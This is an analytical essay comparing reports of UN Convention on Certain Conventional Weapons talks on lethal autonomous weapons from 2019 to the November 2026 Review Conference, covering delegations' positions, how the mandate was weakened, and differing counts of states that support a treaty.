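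Digital Watch identifies speakers at side events. *The human role in LAWS* (2018), for example, names everyone who spoke at the launch of a study by iPRAW, a research panel funded by the German foreign office. One of them, Marcel Dickow, distinguished between control built into a weapon and control through the procedures for using it. An anonymous speaker made the same distinction at the March 2019 session. That speaker might have represented Germany or iPRAW, but the similarity is not enough to attribute the remark to either.

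### What the delegations argued in 2019

The session reports contain four main arguments:

- **Existing law is enough.** Russia argued that international law already limits these weapons and needs no update. It did not want automated systems already in service to become a special category subject to restrictions or bans.
- **Autonomy may spare civilians.** Russia expected more accurate weapons to cause fewer accidental strikes. The United States added that the technology could help to investigate possible violations of the law.
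- **Human control is indispensable.** Many European delegations considered it the only way to comply with humanitarian law. Some speakers wanted people always to be able to change or abort an attack.
- **New law is needed.** The Non-Aligned Movement proposed binding rules. Another speaker called humanitarian law a good basis but thought it did not cover everything specific to the technology.

The states fall into more than two camps on these arguments. Japan warned in its paper that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not allow meaningful human control, but it recommended sharing information and building confidence between states. Russia used existing law to argue against a ban, but one delegation argued that existing law already prohibits weapons without human control, because such weapons cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precautions.

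The claim about sparing civilians depends partly on how well the weapons work outside a test range. One delegation pointed out that an algorithm may give different results in different environments, so states would have to test it in realistic conditions. A drone that recognises tanks reliably in open desert might do much worse in a town full of lorries. Weapons that keep learning are even harder to review because their behaviour may change after the test.

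### One morning in three accounts

The meeting on the second morning, 26 March 2019, was about whether LAWS make humanitarian law harder to apply. Two other documents cover the same discussion. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) covers the whole year by subject. ICT4Peace (2019), a foundation concerned with technology and peace, published Regina Surber's account of the March session.

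| Argument | Digital Watch | United Nations | ICT4Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | United States, which said that existing law applies | "Other delegations" | United States, United Kingdom |
| Autonomy could improve compliance with the law | United States | "Several delegations" | United States, United Kingdom, Russia |
| New binding rules are needed | Non-Aligned Movement and an unnamed speaker | "Some" | 28 states that wanted a complete ban |
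| "Human control" is not a useful term | Nobody | "Some delegations" | United States, Russia, Australia |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Someone who read only Digital Watch's account of that morning could think everyone agreed on human control. According to ICT4Peace, the United States objected that people interpret the term differently, Russia called it subjective and easy to politicise, and Australia had a broader idea of control than most states. ICT4Peace covers all five days, so they may have raised these points at another sitting.

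The chair's summary names no states, but it gives a rough idea of how much support each view had. For example, "many" delegations thought that only humans can comply with humanitarian law, while "a few" discussed whether autonomy could improve compliance. Digital Watch's report and the summary letter the agenda items differently, so it is safer to match them by subject. Item 5(d) is the characterisation of LAWS in the report and military applications in the summary.

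ICT4Peace is the most useful of the three for finding out who said what, but it mixes reporting with interpretation. It suggests that some states objected to "human control" to slow the talks down, and it qualifies several attributions with "arguably". Its footnote lists only 27 of the 28 states said to want a ban. The 27 include China, which later abstained on all three General Assembly resolutions. ICT4Peace also notes that African delegations were largely absent from the debate, possibly because a UN group on outer space was meeting at the same time.

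Digital Watch's reports on the first day are dated 26 March, the day after the sittings. Its report on the second morning is dated 19 April, more than three weeks after the sitting and 15 days after ICT4Peace's account of the whole week. Anyone who needed to follow the session while it was still going on would have needed another source.

### Newer reports and how to check them

Reaching Critical Will names more speakers. It is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a treaty. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, covers the March 2026 session and attributes arguments to Pakistan, Belgium and the United States. The US delegation wanted to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care"; it had also objected to the term seven years earlier. Pakistan replied to states with similar objections that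 safeguards should be judged by whether they meet new problems, not by whether the words already appear in the law.

The campaign's publications also record how support grew. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to "move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will. By the end of the March 2026 session, a group of African states and others had joined, bringing the total to more than 70. These states supported negotiations on a particular draft, which is not quite the same as supporting a binding treaty.

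Varella is open about her own position. She links the US delegation's stance to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons, but quotes no delegate who made that link. She also had no access to two evenings of informal consultations, which were closed to civil society.

For meetings in the second half of 2026, the United Nations (2026) has machine-generated transcripts that can help check a quotation. They are not official records, and the software makes mistakes, such as writing "stroke" for the slashes in document numbers, so a search for a number may find nothing.

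On Digital Watch, the notice for the March 2026 session is a good starting point. The notice does not give positions, but Digital Watch links each session report to its event, so checking the event's page is more reliable than searching for a country's name, which may not appear in the report.

### What each side wanted in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. States arrived with very different ideas of what should follow the expert group's September report:

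- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.
- Peru's proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol within two years. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the chair of the conference with this plan.
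- The United Kingdom, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding.
- The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.
- Russia had not announced a position beforehand, but its foreign ministry considered it premature to develop restrictions or bans.

The United States repeated its 2019 argument that international law already provides a framework for warfare. Supporters of a treaty think the existing rules leave too much open. Campaigners told The Straits Times that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably and make fatal errors, and the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons.

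Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a person would be illegal even if it worked perfectly, while one that attacks radar stations could remain legal if a person supervised it and there were limits on where and for how long it operated. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for similar prohibitions just before the conference, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

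Any such treaty would be hard to verify. As ICT4Peace pointed out in 2019, nobody can see from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. An inspector might find a working abort button on a drone, but its owner could change the software the next day. A treaty would still bind governments that intend to comply, but a government that distrusts its rivals would have a reason to hesitate.

The three European governments in the middle wanted slightly different things. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays a Politico report that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats said the United Kingdom was resisting binding rules, along with the United States, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Japan's inclusion is consistent with its 2019 paper,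 because a state can want human control without wanting a treaty that requires it.

### How many states want a treaty

Stop Killer Robots has published a count of 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, but it also told Edwards that 130 were in favour and about a dozen opposed. The higher figure must include states outside the CCW, which has 128 parties.

The lower figure is closer to what reporters found at the conference. Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the Guardian reported more than 100. Anyone repeating one of these numbers needs to know whether it includes states outside the CCW, and whether it counts states that asked only for negotiations or just those that asked for a binding treaty.

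### Russia and the observers

Before the conference, a senior Western diplomat told The Straits Times that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from taking the floor. A dispute over observers then held up the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc reports that Russia kept observers out and that the talks went ahead informally to get around its veto.

Such disputes were not new. Reaching Critical Will complained in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) that some states had prevented substantial debates at earlier CCW meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking participation. It thought this might explain why it was so hard to find anyone willing to chair the Review Conference.

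The move to informal talks also made it harder to find out who said what. Much of the reporting on the last night relies on unnamed diplomats and on drafts that delegates saw on a screen.

### How the mandate became weaker

The most detailed account of the drafting is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, so his verdict on the outcome is predictable, but he quotes the successive versions:

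1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the key passages were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
4. During the night, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
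5. At about 2 a.m., the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
6. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly objected to all the words removed in the last step. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

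The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on LAWS, but did not decide the instrument's legal form. The group is due to meet in March and August 2027 and to report back in 2028.

### Collapse or progress

The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed. The Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground", but it also quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News. She conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The press report that Ziegler reproduced called the result "minimal consensus".

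These reports largely agree on the facts but compare the outcome with different things. The conference failed to deliver what most states wanted, since it authorised neither treaty negotiations nor any prohibition, but it made a small advance on the previous mandate. The expert group used to work on "elements of an instrument" and now has to produce the instrument itself. "Minimal consensus" is the most accurate description, because "collapse" could suggest that the talks had ended.

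Under the new mandate, the CCW could still adopt the instrument as a binding protocol in 2028 if every party agreed. Løvold thinks this route is so vulnerable to further delays that states serious about rules should now work outside the CCW. ICT4Peace warned in 2019 that a ban agreed without the leading developers of these weapons might drive development into secrecy.

It is less clear whether the conference adopted a final declaration, the usual statement on the convention as a whole. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that it did on 20 November, but the article relies on a draft of the final report and appeared that afternoon, about 12 hours before the talks ended. Officials often write such drafts in advance as though the adoption had already happened, so the draft does not prove that the conference adopted the declaration. The adopted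 final report would settle the question, and its document number should begin with CCW/CONF.VII.
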